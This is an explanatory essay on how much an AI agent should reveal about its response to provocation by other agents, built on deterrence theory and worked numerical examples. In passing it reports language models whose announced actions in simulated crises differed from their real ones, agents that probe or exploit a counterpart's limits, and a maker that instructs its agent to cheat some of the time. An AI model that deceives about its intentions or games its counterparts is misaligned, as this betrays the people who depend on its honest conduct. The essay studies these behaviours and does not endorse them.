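# Strategic Ambiguity or Published Policy: How AI Agents Should Disclose Their Response to Provocation

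## What an AI agent can disclose or withhold about its response to provocation

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task on someone's behalf and takes actions, such as placing orders or running other software, without a person approving each one. When companies use these agents, the agents deal with one another, and sometimes a counterpart cheats, probes for weakness or malfunctions. Designers have to decide how an agent will respond and how much its counterparts may know about that response beforehand. Governments have faced the question of disclosure for decades in military deterrence, where much of the vocabulary comes from.

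Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent buys parts from a supplier's agent. The two firms run joint demand forecasts on rented machines and have agreed to split 1,000 hours of computing a month equally. On the 20th, the usage log shows that the supplier's agent has used 560 hours. A forecasting job may have crashed, restarted and run twice, or the supplier's agent may have taken the extra 60 hours to find out whether anyone reads the log. The log entry looks the same either way, and the manufacturer's agent would be responding to it even by doing nothing.

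A *provocation* is any act by a counterpart that harms or tests an agent, whether deliberate or accidental, so the overdraft counts either way. The purchasing agent's *disposition* is what it would actually do about this or any other overdraft, even if nobody has written it down. A *declared policy* is a public statement of how the agent will respond, such as a contract clause under which it suspends the supplier's access after any overdraft above 50 hours. The declaration may not match the disposition. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models announced an intended action each turn before choosing a real one, and the two matched only about 70% of the time. A *verifiable disposition* is one that the supplier can check for itself, without relying on the word of the manufacturer or the agent's developer.

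*Exploitation* means gaining at an agent's expense by using knowledge of what it will tolerate or concede. A supplier's agent that knows about the 50-hour clause can take 49 extra hours every month at no risk. *Mistaken escalation* is conflict that starts or grows because a party misread an act, an intention or a policy. Here the purchasing agent mistakes a crashed job for theft and suspends the supplier's access. The supplier's agent, which has no record of wrongdoing, treats the suspension as an attack and holds back a shipment.

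### Five things to show or hide

An agent can disclose or withhold at least five separate things about its response to provocation, so it can be open about some and secretive about others.

| What the agent can show or hide | What it settles in the quota case |
|---|---|
| Capability | Whether the purchasing agent can suspend access and reclaim hours, or can only complain |
| Rule of response | What it does after an overdraft: warn, charge, suspend, or some sequence of these |
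| Threshold | How many hours over the limit set the rule in motion |
| Outcome of a random draw | If the agent audits only some overdrafts, whether it will audit this one |
| First strike | Whether it would ever suspend access before the supplier had overdrawn at all |

States already treat some of these separately. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so it withholds the capability. Britain openly acknowledges its missile submarines but does not say whether they would fire back after a first strike had destroyed the government, so it withholds the rule. India has declared a policy of no first use. Deep Cuts, an arms-control project, finds that nearly every state's deterrence strategy uses both transparency and ambiguity. *Strategic ambiguity*, which American doctrine calls "calculated ambiguity", means deliberately leaving counterparts unsure whether, when or how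 a response will come. A state or an agent can be ambiguous about one row of the table and publish the others.

Capability and rule need separate rows because a counterpart can be wrong about either one. According to *Deterrence and Perception* (1982), an essay by the political scientist Robert Jervis, deterrence can fail if the two sides disagree about how much harm one of them can inflict or how likely it is to do so. A supplier's agent will ignore a clause threatening suspension if it does not know that the purchasing agent can suspend access. Even if it does know, it may still doubt that anybody would suspend a supplier of essential parts.

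Designers can easily treat the threshold as part of the rule, but they then lose the option of disclosing the rule while withholding the threshold. "We suspend access after a serious overdraft" discloses the rule without the number of hours that triggers it. A supplier who knew that number could stop just short of it, at 49 hours. When a government publishes its threshold, commentators tend to call it a red line.

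### Ambiguous and random are different

A response can be hard to predict because the counterpart does not know the policy, or because the policy itself involves chance. Suppose the manufacturer publishes a policy that its purchasing agent audits one overdraft in four, picked by a random number generator, and charges back five times the excess whenever it audits. This is a *randomised response*, and it is not ambiguous. The supplier's agent cannot tell whether this month's overdraft will be audited, but it can work out that overdrawing by 60 hours brings an average charge of 75 (a quarter of 300), for a net loss of 15. If the manufacturer announces only that it "may audit", the supplier's agent has to guess the odds. If it guesses one in forty, it expects an average charge of 7.5 for the same 60 hours, and overdrawing seems profitable. A policy that involves no chance, such as suspension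 at exactly 50 hours, is also ambiguous while nobody outside the firm knows about it.

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between learning an AI agent's probabilities and learning its actual move. One player can pay to analyse a robot that will act for the other. "Mixed-strategy simulation" shows her the robot's probabilities, and "pure-strategy simulation" shows her the move it will make. If the robot plays rock, paper and scissors with probability one third each, knowing the probabilities doesn't help her, but knowing the move lets her win every game.

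Their results also show that disclosing a robot's odds of cooperating can fail to build trust where disclosing its actual move would succeed. Alice may lend $100,000 to Bob, whose robot then either splits a $40,000 profit with her or steals the money. She can first pay $2,000 to analyse the robot. If the analysis shows the actual move, there is an equilibrium in which both do better than they would without it. If it shows only the odds, Bob has a reason to lower the robot's probability of cooperating, p, to just above the point where Alice would stop lending. Her expected gain from lending, in thousands of dollars, is 20p − 100(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 100/120, or about 83.3%. With p just above that figure, Alice cannot earn back her $2,000, so she has no reason to pay for the analysis. Without the analysis, Bob has no reason to submit an honest robot, so the only equilibrium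 left is one in which Alice doesn't lend. The odds become useful again if Alice can also lend on safer, less profitable terms, because Bob then has to keep the cooperation rate at about 88% or she will choose those terms instead.

These theorems apply to idealised players who always pick their best reply, in a game about trust rather than retaliation. Still, a designer who promises to be "transparent about a randomised policy" has to say whether that means disclosing the probability of each response or the result of the random draw.

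### Two accounts of how conflict starts

How dangerous a disclosure looks depends on how one thinks conflicts begin. Jervis set out two accounts, both about states, in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* and returned to them in *War and Misperception* (1988).

In the deterrence model, war comes because an aggressor underestimates how willing its opponents are to fight. *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, an MIT OpenCourseWare handout from a 2017 course on American foreign policy, attributes this to two errors. First, the defender makes a concession in the false hope of calming the aggressor, which concludes that threats work and demands more. The defender then makes serious threats, but by now the aggressor does not believe them, goes too far and sets off the war.

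In the spiral model, two states have differences they could have bridged. One punishes the other, expecting better behaviour. The other becomes frightened or angry and hardens its position, so the first decides the punishment was too mild. One of the handout's explanations is psychological. Each side underestimates its own aggressiveness, believes the other forced it to act as it did, and assumes the other knows this. It therefore mistakes a frightened reaction for a bluff by an opponent who is "just testing".

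Under the deterrence model, disclosing leniency looks dangerous. An exploitative supplier will treat a published 50-hour threshold as an allowance. It will stop worrying about the clause if the manufacturer admits that its agent cannot really suspend access, and if the manufacturer promises never to strike first, it will know it can prepare safely. Under the spiral model, the danger is in appearing menacing. If the manufacturer announces that its agent can lock the supplier out within a second and will do so at the first overdraft, a supplier with a faulty job scheduler may think the manufacturer is preparing a lockout, and its agent may start hoarding hours. Disclosing the margin for error and the promise not to move first would reassure that supplier, but under the deterrence model the manufacturer should withhold both. Saying nothing is also risky, because an aggressor can take silence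 for weak resolve and a nervous counterpart can take it as a sign that the manufacturer is planning something.

Jervis thought the two camps disagreed less about theory than about the intentions of the particular opponent. He judged that, on balance, states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. When another state does something unexpected and unwelcome, decision-makers usually conclude that they misread its motives rather than its situation. In the quota case, the same error would be mistaking a fault for a test. His examples include Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, who saw no danger of Chinese intervention as US troops advanced toward the Yalu River in the Korean War, because he assumed the Chinese understood that the troops were no threat to them. When China did intervene, American leaders attributed it to unremitting hostility. This evidence is about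 people who run states, and applying it to language models would require separate testing.

Jervis granted that the models only approximate even the two world wars that inspired them. He also warned that mounting hostility is not always a spiral. Japan and the United States exchanged ever sharper threats in the 1930s because their aims really were incompatible. Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, complains that Jervis never spelled out what a spiral consists of, and describes one type in which a state knowingly takes measures for its own security that also threaten others. This type can occur without anyone misreading anything. If both agents can see that the shared hours will run out before the month ends, each has reason to draw on them early, and a statement of policy alone does not solve that problem.

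A state often cannot find out which kind of opponent it faces, so Jervis recommended policies that will not fail disastrously if the state's assumption about its opponent is wrong. Such policies should be firm enough not to embolden an aggressor and reassuring enough not to frighten anyone else. He added that neither decision-makers nor academics had fully worked out how to design them.

### What changes when the agent is software

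Jervis wrote that statesmen might correct their misperceptions if they could listen in on an adversary's deliberations. He cited a historian's remark that the czar's telegrams to his London ambassador would have reassured even the most suspicious minister in Disraeli's cabinet. But if the British had been able to read such telegrams, the Russians could have used that access to deceive them, so the telegrams would have proved nothing. The problem is less absolute for AI agents, because a counterpart can sometimes examine the system that will make the decision.

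*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) observes that software is commonly copied, and that copies or near-copies of one agent may act for different people. If a thousand manufacturers run the same purchasing agent with the same settings, a supplier that discovers in one deal the threshold at which the agent responds to provocation has discovered it for all of them. A good record built up by one copy is also evidence about the rest.

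A supplier with access to a copy can also present it with the overdraft repeatedly before any real overdraft happens, and may learn a policy that the manufacturer meant to keep vague. Such testing can help both parties. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) describes a saver with $100,000 who can spend $7,000 to try out an AI money manager in a sandbox before trusting it. In the equilibrium with testing, she tests five times in six, the manager's maker instructs it to cheat 7% of the time, and both do better than if she walked away. The paper also describes games in which testing leaves both players worse off, including some where cooperation depends on the tested player keeping some privacy.

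Developers can publish the text of a policy, the agent's code, or its weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves). The text only declares how the agent will respond. Code lets another program read the rule directly, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) says that programs can be transparent to one another in a way that humans cannot. Weights let a counterpart run the agent, but it is harder to read a response rule from them. Even when code is readable, its readers can mispredict what the agent will do. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) proves that some agents with fully visible policies that look cooperative defect against each other, while others that seem certain to defect end up cooperating.

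Few authors have asked directly how much an AI agent should reveal about its response to provocation, and the closest recent work covers other subjects. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) weighs credible public commitments against the escalation that rigid ones might cause, but it considers commitments by the United States to protect its AI industry from foreign governments. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) finds that a system that controls what it releases about itself does not always gain from full opacity, but the system it studies is a classifier whose users adapt to its decisions.

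The plainest statement of the question for AI agents may be the cartoon that opens Conitzer's slides in *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*. One self-driving car asks another whether its occupant would take back control and pull over if the first car tailgated it. The second car declines to tell. The first takes the refusal as an answer and orders it to move aside. When the second car says this must be a bluff, the first asks whether it wants to take the chance. In a 2023 talk titled *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer called such behavior "funny or silly" and said he did not expect it of real self-driving cars. He was objecting to the habit of picturing AI agents as separate, humanlike individuals, and later in the slides he asks whether a network of such cars is one agent or many.

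## A worked example: the same provocation under five response policies

An invented case with invented figures, simpler than the quota dispute, allows a numerical comparison of the policies. Agent B can take x units from agent A. If A does not respond, B keeps them. If A responds, B loses the x units and a further 12, and A loses K in the conflict. If p is the chance of a response, B's expected gain is x(1 − p) − 12p. Occasionally, in a round when B takes nothing on purpose, it takes 3 units by accident.

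| A's policy | What B takes on purpose | Chance that A responds to that | A's expected loss from it | What an accident of 3 units brings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published threshold of 10 | Just under 10 | 0% | Just under 10 | No response |
| Hidden threshold between 0 and 20 | 4 | 20% | 3.2 + 0.2K | A response 15% of the time |
| Published lottery with odds of x/20 | 4 | 20% | 3.2 + 0.2K | A response 15% of the time |
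| Published threshold of zero | Nothing | Does not arise | 0 | A response every time |
| Published charge of 1.5x | Nothing | Does not arise | 0 | A bill for 4.5 |

The row for the hidden threshold holds only if B has the right idea of where the threshold might be.

### Publishing the threshold or hiding it

If A announces that it will respond to anything above 10, B takes just under 10 and there is no conflict. Governments that draw red lines against nuclear programmes have a similar problem, and Altman and Miller study how weaknesses in each kind of line let a state advance its programme while limiting the punishment. But a 3-unit accident on top of a deliberate 9.9 would cross A's line, so if B sometimes malfunctions, it has reason to stay further below 10.

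Suppose A keeps the threshold secret, and B knows only that it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 20. The average is still 10. The chance that x exceeds the threshold is x/20, so B's expected gain is x(1 − x/20) − 12x/20, which simplifies to 0.4x − x²/20. This is largest at x = 4, so B takes 4 units. One time in five, the threshold is below 4, and A responds and loses K. Otherwise, A loses the 4 units. A's expected loss is therefore 3.2 + 0.2K, which is below 10 only if K is below 34.

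This comparison is somewhat biased toward secrecy, because A could also publish a lower threshold. If A publishes a threshold of 3, B takes 3, A loses 3 whatever K is, and an accident of 3 still goes unpunished. A would publish a threshold as high as 10 to allow for bigger accidents. An accident of 8 units always draws a response under the published threshold of 3, and draws one 40% of the time under the hidden threshold.

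B may also be wrong about the range. If it believes the threshold lies between 0 and 40, it maximises 0.7x − x²/40 and takes 14. It expects a response 35% of the time but meets one 70% of the time, so it loses 4.2 on average instead of gaining the 4.9 it expected. All of the additional conflict is mistaken escalation. A's expected loss becomes 4.2 + 0.7K, so hiding the threshold now beats publishing 10 only if K is below about 8.3.

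More generally, if B believes the range runs from 0 to T, B takes (T − 12)/2, or nothing when T is 12 or less. A therefore gains when B thinks A is stricter than it is, and loses when B thinks A is more lenient. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) found a comparable trade-off in a model of a small power that refuses arms inspections. Ambiguity reduces the small power's need to acquire weapons, but it also hides information and can lead to harmful mistakes. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), which studies people adapting to a classifier whose cut-off they have to estimate, calls the loss from hiding such a rule the "price of opacity".

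### A lottery, zero tolerance and a charge

A can get the effect of the hidden threshold without the secrecy by publishing a rule that it will respond with probability x/20 and drawing a random number after each take. B's calculation is the same as before, so it takes 4 and meets a response 20% of the time. But B cannot make the mistake about the range if it believes the published rule.

A could also choose better odds. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, a 1960 book about states and abstract players, Schelling (1980) works out the lowest probability at which a threat still deters. Applied to this example, his formula gives x/(x + 12). B has no reason to take 4 units once the chance of a response is above 25%, or 3 units once it is above 20%. Odds of x/20 are below that threshold for every take under 8 units, so B still finds it worth taking something. If A published odds slightly above x/(x +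 12), B would not take anything on purpose, and an accidental take of 3 units would draw a response only slightly more than 20% of the time.

Schelling gave two reasons not to threaten certain retaliation, even though a successful threat never has to be carried out. First, the threat may fail because A has misjudged what B wants, B did not get the message, or B is unable to comply. A then has to carry out a punishment that hurts both of them. Second, the threat may lead to punishment by accident, as when a watchdog bites someone who is not trespassing. If a dog that is more ready to bite intruders is also more ready to bite innocent people, the owner wants one just fierce enough to deter intruders.

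A published threshold of zero is stricter. B takes nothing on purpose, but each accident makes B lose 12 and A lose K. If K is 30 and accidents happen in one round in ten, A loses an average of 3 a round, compared with about 9.3 under the published threshold of 10. If accidents happen in every second round, A loses 15 a round, compared with about 6.5. Zero tolerance therefore suits A if its counterparts rarely malfunction or if K is low.

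Under the last policy, A bills B instead of retaliating. B keeps what it took and pays A one and a half times as much, so it loses half a unit for each unit it takes on purpose. If B takes 3 units by accident, it pays 4.5, a net loss of 1.5, and neither side suffers losses from a conflict. Schelling noted that threatening a fraction of a penalty for certain has much the same effect as threatening the whole penalty with a fractional probability. With a 20% chance of losing 3 units and another 12, B loses 3 on average, the same as with a certain charge of 3. But a lottery still produces the full conflict whenever the draw goes against B. A has less need of a lottery if it can divide the penalty into small amounts and collect them.

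### Doubt about retaliation and doubt about a first strike

So far, B could always avoid a response by taking nothing on purpose and having no accidents. Now suppose A might also strike B without provocation. B would lose 30 in such a strike, but can prevent it by disabling A first, at a loss of 6. If B waits, its expected loss is 30 times the chance of a strike, so B pre-empts if it puts that chance above 6/30, or 20%.

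Uncertainty about what A will do can deter B or provoke it, depending on whether B is unsure about retaliation or a first strike. If B thinks there is a 30% chance that A will retaliate for a theft of 4 units, it leaves the units alone, because it can avoid retaliation by behaving well. If B thinks there is a 30% chance that A will strike first, it attacks, because good behaviour gives it no protection against an unprovoked strike.

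A designer who writes that "A will take whatever measures it considers necessary" creates both doubts at once. Schelling warned states against this. He wrote that it may be useful to keep an enemy guessing about some plans, but that a state that is not planning a surprise attack should make sure the enemy can see that. In the example, A could hide its threshold and still publish a promise never to strike first. In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008) similarly distinguish predatory from pre-emptive motives for conflict. In their model, weapons always deter when the players have complete information, but not when the players assess their situation differently.

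B might also grow more afraid by worrying that A is afraid of B. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether fear could build this way between two rational players, and the version in his book gives a partly reassuring answer. He values peace at 1 for each side, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, a simultaneous attack at 0 and falling victim to surprise at −0.5. Each side also has a known chance of attacking through error or irrationality. In this model, fear of the other's fear never raises the risk gradually. If the chance of an attack through error or irrationality is 20% for both, neither attacks on purpose, and thinking about the other's fears adds nothing to the danger. If it is above 50% for either one, both attack.

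That result depends on both sides knowing the chances. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) models two leaders who each know their own cost of attacking but not the other's, and there the fear does spread. In an example with invented figures, costs are spread evenly between 0 and 25, a leader caught unprepared loses 30, and one who attacks an unprepared opponent gains 1. The 4% of leaders whose cost is below 1 attack whatever they expect. Fear of them makes leaders with costs up to about 2.2 attack too, which raises the share who attack to 9%. Further rounds of reasoning raise it to 14%, 20% and then 28%, by which point a leader with B's cost of 6 also attacks. Eventually everyone attacks, although 96% would not have attacked an opponent they knew to be peaceful. The spread can stop partway only if some leaders find attacking costlier than being caught unprepared.

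In another case from the same paper, vagueness restrains both greedy and fearful opponents, though it concerns weapons rather than a response. A greedy power attacks a small country if it thinks the country is probably unarmed, and a fearful power attacks if it thinks the country is probably armed. Suppose the greedy power holds back once the chance of weapons reaches 30%, and the fearful one holds back as long as that chance stays below 60%. A country that tries to arm itself, with a 40% chance of success, is safe from both if it reveals nothing, but revealing the truth would bring an attack from one or the other. Baliga and Sjöström call the greedy power "deterred by doubt". Whether or not it is armed, the country keeps silent only because it does not know which kind of power it faces.

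B will hold back from taking 4 units only if it puts the chance that Agent A retaliates above 25%, and from pre-empting only if it puts the chance that A strikes first below 20%. A vague statement that leads B to give both the same probability therefore can't prevent both actions. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjostrom, 2020) gives a rough guide to which danger matters more. In its bargaining game, aggression provokes aggression when the losses from conflict are small and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, toughness makes the other side back down.

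### What the numbers take for granted

A has to carry out its policy, and it will often not want to. Suppose K is 20 and B takes 11 units in defiance of the published threshold of 10. A can spend 20 to recover 11, or let the matter go. Under the hidden threshold, A is more tempted to let it go, because it would be spending 20 to recover 4. B can work this out, so secrecy helps only if A has fixed the threshold in advance and cannot reconsider. Schelling objected to "keeping the enemy guessing" for the same reason when all it means is that a state will decide later whether to retaliate, since the enemy can guess that the state will prefer not to.

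Saying that one is committed may not help either. Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, point out that a state that would back down has the same incentive to say it will fight as a state that would fight. They discuss laws and automated algorithms as ways for a state to bind itself, but in their model the state binds itself only to a rule for signalling its resolve and stays free to back down. The charge is easier to believe because A gains by collecting it, but if B refuses to pay, A again needs a response.

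The example assumes that B calculates its expected payoff. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026), a model of states, makes the same simplification by assuming that the adversary attacks whenever its expected payoff is above zero. A malfunctioning agent may take 14 units under any of the five policies. Even a rational B can't calculate the odds if A has hidden the range as well as the threshold. If B then prepares for the worst, it treats the threshold as zero and takes nothing, which is better for A than any result above from hiding only the threshold. If it guessed hopefully, it would take 14 or more. *Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment* finds similar worst-case reasoning among states. When nobody can put odds on American intervention, China is deterred as if the United States would defend Taiwan, while Taiwan prepares as if it would not.

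Finally, A has to see correctly what B did. Schelling notes that a warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane, and that for a given budget, guarding against one error usually means accepting more of the other. If A overlooks some takes, the charge of 1.5x deters only as long as A catches more than two in three. If A sees takes that never happened, zero tolerance punishes an agent that did nothing, and the charge gives A a reason not to look hard for the error, since A profits from every false bill. The published threshold of 10 can also fail. If B takes 9.5 but A's log shows 10.5, A responds. B knows that it kept to the published rule, so to B this looks like an unprovoked first strike.

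## The case for keeping the response uncertain

A supplier's agent that takes 49 extra hours a month under a manufacturer's published limit of 50 is using what strategists call salami tactics. *National Security Strategy* (Slantchev, 2014), a set of lecture notes on threats between states, applies the term to opponents who advance in steps too small to trigger the threatened response. If the manufacturer never discloses its limit, the supplier can't be sure that any step is safe.

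Supporters of ambiguity also expect it to deter cautious opponents. *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats* (Sagan, 2000) quotes William Cohen, the American defense secretary, who said in 1998 that ambiguity about nuclear weapons added to the country's security because an adversary with chemical or biological weapons could not be sure how the United States would respond. An opponent who fears the worst response may hold back even if it thinks that response is unlikely, so a defender can benefit from the possibility of a response it would probably never choose.

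Ambiguity also leaves the defender free to do nothing. Suppose the manufacturer has published its suspension clause, and the overdraft comes in the week when it most needs the supplier's parts. It must either enforce the clause and hurt itself, or show every supplier that it may not enforce it. If it had said only that it takes overdrafts seriously, it could let this one pass. In *The Strategic Uses of Ambiguity in Cyberspace* (Institute for National Security Studies, Israel, 2011), Martin Libicki, a scholar of cyberwarfare, argues that ambiguity gives third parties similar freedom. When a state will not say what it has done or would do, and nobody can prove it, other states can choose to object or pretend that nothing happened. He calls this a "fig leaf" and thinks it can work even when it fools no one.

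Finally, one vague statement can satisfy audiences that want different things. NSI's *Risk and ambiguity in the Gray Zone* (2017) gives the example of an American reconnaissance plane that made a forced landing on China's Hainan Island in 2001. A letter ended the crisis because each government could interpret it differently for its own public. The United States also leaves open whether it would fight for Taiwan, because a firm promise might embolden Taiwan to declare independence and a firm refusal might embolden China to invade. President Biden said several times that the United States would defend the island, and each time the White House said that policy had not changed. In May 2026, President Trump said that he had replied "I do not talk about that" when Xi Jinping asked him directly.

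### Calculated ambiguity as American policy

In January 1991, days before the American-led offensive to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, President George H. W. Bush wrote to Saddam Hussein that Iraq would "pay a terrible price" for using chemical or biological weapons. He did not specify the response. Journalists asked whether he meant nuclear weapons, and his spokesman quickly discounted the idea. On 5 February, Bush told reporters that it was better never to say what one was considering, because he wanted Saddam to "think very carefully" before a chemical attack. James Baker, his secretary of state, later called the policy "calculated ambiguity". Defense Secretary William Perry was still following it in 1996, when he promised an overwhelming response to a chemical attack but declined to say what it would be.

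The Strategic Advisory Group's *Essentials of Post-Cold War Deterrence* (1995) recounts Bush's warnings with approval and draws general advice from them. The group advised US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear weapons. According to Nukestrat's *SAG Study*, the work began in 1993, when the command's head asked what would make a credible threat against a regional power. A command spokesman told Government Executive (1998) that a contractor had prepared the document, so it is better evidence of how military advisers reasoned than of official policy.

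The advice is that the United States should tell an adversary which acts it wants to prevent and show that it has the means and the will to punish them. It should leave no doubt that the consequences would be terrible, but stay vague about what they would be. It should also avoid saying which acts it would tolerate, so that the adversary does not know how far it can go without being punished.

But the document also advises against any promise of no first use, and recommends keeping the adversary unsure whether American action would be a response or a pre-emptive attack. This creates the doubt about a first strike that Schelling told states to remove. It also fits badly with the document's advice that the adversary should always see a way out.

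Ambiguity towards one audience can also weaken a promise to another. In April 1995, the United States pledged not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, except in response to an attack made in alliance with a nuclear power. The pledge covered many of the states that might use chemical weapons. According to Sagan, critics of calculated ambiguity argued that hinting at nuclear retaliation for chemical attacks undercut the pledge and encouraged other countries to want nuclear weapons.

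### The commitment trap

Iraq did not use chemical or biological weapons in the 1991 war, and supporters of the doctrine took this as proof that the doctrine worked. The Strategic Advisory Group says that United Nations inspectors found copies of Bush's letter all over Iraq and guessed that it had been effective. Sagan's review concludes that nobody knows what effect, if any, the nuclear hints had. American officials had also threatened to overthrow the regime, and that threat could explain Saddam's restraint equally well.

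Bush and Baker later wrote in their memoirs that Bush had already decided against nuclear retaliation, even for a chemical attack. Bush and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, wrote that they avoided nuclear threats because it is bad practice to threaten something one does not intend to do. They left the matter open in public because they saw "no point in undermining the deterrence it might be offering". On this account, ambiguity gave the United States whatever deterrence the hint provided without limiting its freedom of action.

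Sagan thinks this freedom is partly an illusion. If an adversary uses chemical weapons after an American threat, the president will feel compelled to retaliate with nuclear weapons to protect a reputation for honouring commitments. Sagan calls this the "commitment trap". The same pressure makes the threat credible, so the United States cannot have the extra deterrence without a higher chance of using nuclear weapons when it would rather not. In *Correspondence*, a later reply to critics, he extended the argument to threats "stated ambiguously or clearly".

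He also points out that the memoirs made the bluff harder to repeat. In the next crisis, officials may fear that an adversary will dismiss a vague warning as another bluff, and so may make the threat explicit. He would rather have the United States commit to a prompt and devastating conventional response, which it would be willing to carry out.

The 1991 war did not test the trap, because Iraq never gave Bush a reason to retaliate. But the mechanism is plausible for companies too. If the manufacturer has hinted to all its suppliers that overdrafts will have grave consequences, they will watch how it responds to the first one. The more menacing the hint, the harder it is for the manufacturer to let the overdraft pass. A mild statement leaves it more freedom but presumably deters less.

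### The threat that leaves something to chance

When a state says it will decide later, opponents can often guess that it would prefer not to retaliate. Schelling's way around this was "the threat that leaves something to chance", in which the threatener creates a real risk of disaster for both sides and does not fully control the outcome. In his example, two people are in a rowing boat, and one threatens to capsize it and drown them both unless the other rows. The other won't believe this, but if the first person starts rocking the boat, it might tip over without anyone deciding that it should.

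Some invented figures show why a threat to risk conflict is easier to believe than a threat of certain conflict. Suppose each side would lose 100 in a conflict, and the disputed issue is worth 6 to the defender and 4 to its opponent. The defender would be foolish to make conflict certain over something worth 6, but it might accept a 5% risk of conflict, an average loss of 5, to win its point. The opponent faces the same average loss, which is more than the issue is worth to it, so it gives way. If neither gives way and they take the same risk ten times, the chance of conflict reaches about 40%.

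In a crisis between states, the risk of war can come from an accident, a panicking officer or a misread order. Schelling compared the brink of war to a curved slope where two climbers roped together may slip, rather than a cliff edge from which one chooses to jump.

This argument supports giving up control more than it supports secrecy. If a purchasing agent had a published policy of suspending access at random in 5% of cases, and no one could stop it, the outcome of each case would still be left to chance.

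Schelling also insisted that the boat must really be in danger. *Essentials of Post-Cold War Deterrence* is less strict, recommending that some elements be allowed to appear "potentially 'out of control'" and that a country cultivate a national image as "irrational and vindictive". Appearances may convince an opponent who has only speeches to judge by, but a counterpart that can test a copy of an agent may discover that the agent is only pretending to be erratic. Actually being erratic has drawbacks too. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence*, a language model's erratic behaviour created distrust and was less effective than a more calculating strategy.

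### Doubt as a substitute for weapons

Baliga and Sjöström examine another benefit of ambiguity: a weak state may not need to arm if others think it might already have done so. In their game, a big power can first send a message that has no direct effect on either side's payoff. A small power then decides whether to pay for a weapons programme, which may fail. Next, it decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. Finally, the big power decides whether to attack.

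Each side knows something that the other cannot check. The leader of the big power knows *a*, the gain from attacking an unarmed opponent. The small power knows whether it is "normal" or "crazy", where "crazy" means that it might share its weapons with terrorists. Inspectors can find weapons, but they cannot tell whether the state that owns them is normal or crazy.

Suppose, using invented figures, that *a* is equally likely to lie anywhere from −10 to 10. The big power loses an extra 10 if it attacks an armed opponent. If it leaves the opponent armed, it loses 1 when the opponent is normal and 11 when it is crazy, which averages 2 because one small power in ten is crazy. The small power loses 20 if it is attacked, or 10 if it is armed. Each cell below gives the big power's payoff, then a normal small power's payoff before subtracting the cost of its programme.

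| | Small power is armed | Small power is unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Big power attacks | *a* − 10; −10 | *a*; −20 |
| Big power does not attack | −2 on average; 0 | 0; 0 |

A leader whose *a* is below 0 is a dove, who would not attack the small power even if it were unarmed. A leader whose *a* is above 8 is a hawk, who would attack even if the small power were armed, because *a* − 10 is then better than −2. A leader whose *a* is between 0 and 8 is an opportunist, who wants to attack only if the small power is unarmed. With these figures, half of leaders are doves, 40% are opportunists and 10% are hawks.

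Under full disclosure, the big power always learns whether the small power has weapons. Half of leaders then attack an unarmed country, and one in ten attacks an armed one. The small power's expected loss from an attack is 10 without weapons and 1 with them. If a weapons programme costs 2 and works half the time, it reduces the expected loss by 4.5 on average, so the small power always tries to arm.

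Under full ambiguity, the small power never admits inspectors. Having weapons then no longer makes an attack less likely, because the big power can't see them. They only reduce the loss from an attack, from 20 to 10. In equilibrium, 40% of leaders attack, so the programme saves an average of 2, exactly what it costs. A normal small power is therefore indifferent and tries to arm only about half the time, while a crazy one always tries. The small power ends up armed about 28% of the time, compared with 50% under disclosure. A 28% chance of facing weapons is enough to deter opportunists whose *a* is below 2, who would have attacked a country they knew to be unarmed.

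An unarmed country stays silent because proof of its weakness would raise the chance of attack from 40% to 50%. An armed country also stays silent, because the big power expects every small power to refuse inspectors and would take a display of weapons as a sign that their owner was crazy. If the big power's leader were sure of that, they would attack whenever *a* was above −1, which would raise the chance of attack to 55%. In simpler models of disclosure, the strong reveal themselves, so silence looks like weakness. In this model, the equilibrium depends on how the big power interprets an unexpected display. Baliga and Sjöström defend interpreting it as a sign of craziness by arguing that a crazy owner gains more from keeping its weapons in peacetime, and so has more reason to try showing them.

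Ambiguity also causes mistakes. Opportunists whose *a* is between 2 and 8 attack without knowing whether the small power is armed. In about 28% of those attacks, they hit an armed country they would have left alone had they known. These mistakes can make ambiguity worse than disclosure for the small power. With these figures, its expected loss is 8 under ambiguity and 7.5 under disclosure. If the programme costs 1.75 instead of 2, the small power arms more often, more opportunists hold back, and its expected loss is slightly lower under ambiguity (7) than under disclosure (7.25).

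**Mixed inspections.** Hawks and doves in the big power prefer ambiguity, since inspections would not change what they do and the small power arms less without them. Some opportunists would rather know whether the small power is armed. In the third equilibrium, these opportunists, whose *a* is between 0.5 and 3, open with a tough message that in effect demands inspections. The small power then always tries to arm and shows inspectors any weapons it gets. All other leaders open with a conciliatory message, after which the small power refuses inspections and ends up armed only a quarter of the time. Hawks are among these leaders because they want a weak opponent, and 40% of those who send the conciliatory message go on to attack. If there were too many hawks relative to doves, the message would not reassure the small power and this equilibrium would disappear.

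The argument also holds only if weapons are cheap enough that the small power might buy them. If they are so expensive that it would stay unarmed even under full disclosure, the big power gains nothing from ambiguity.

### Iraq before 2003

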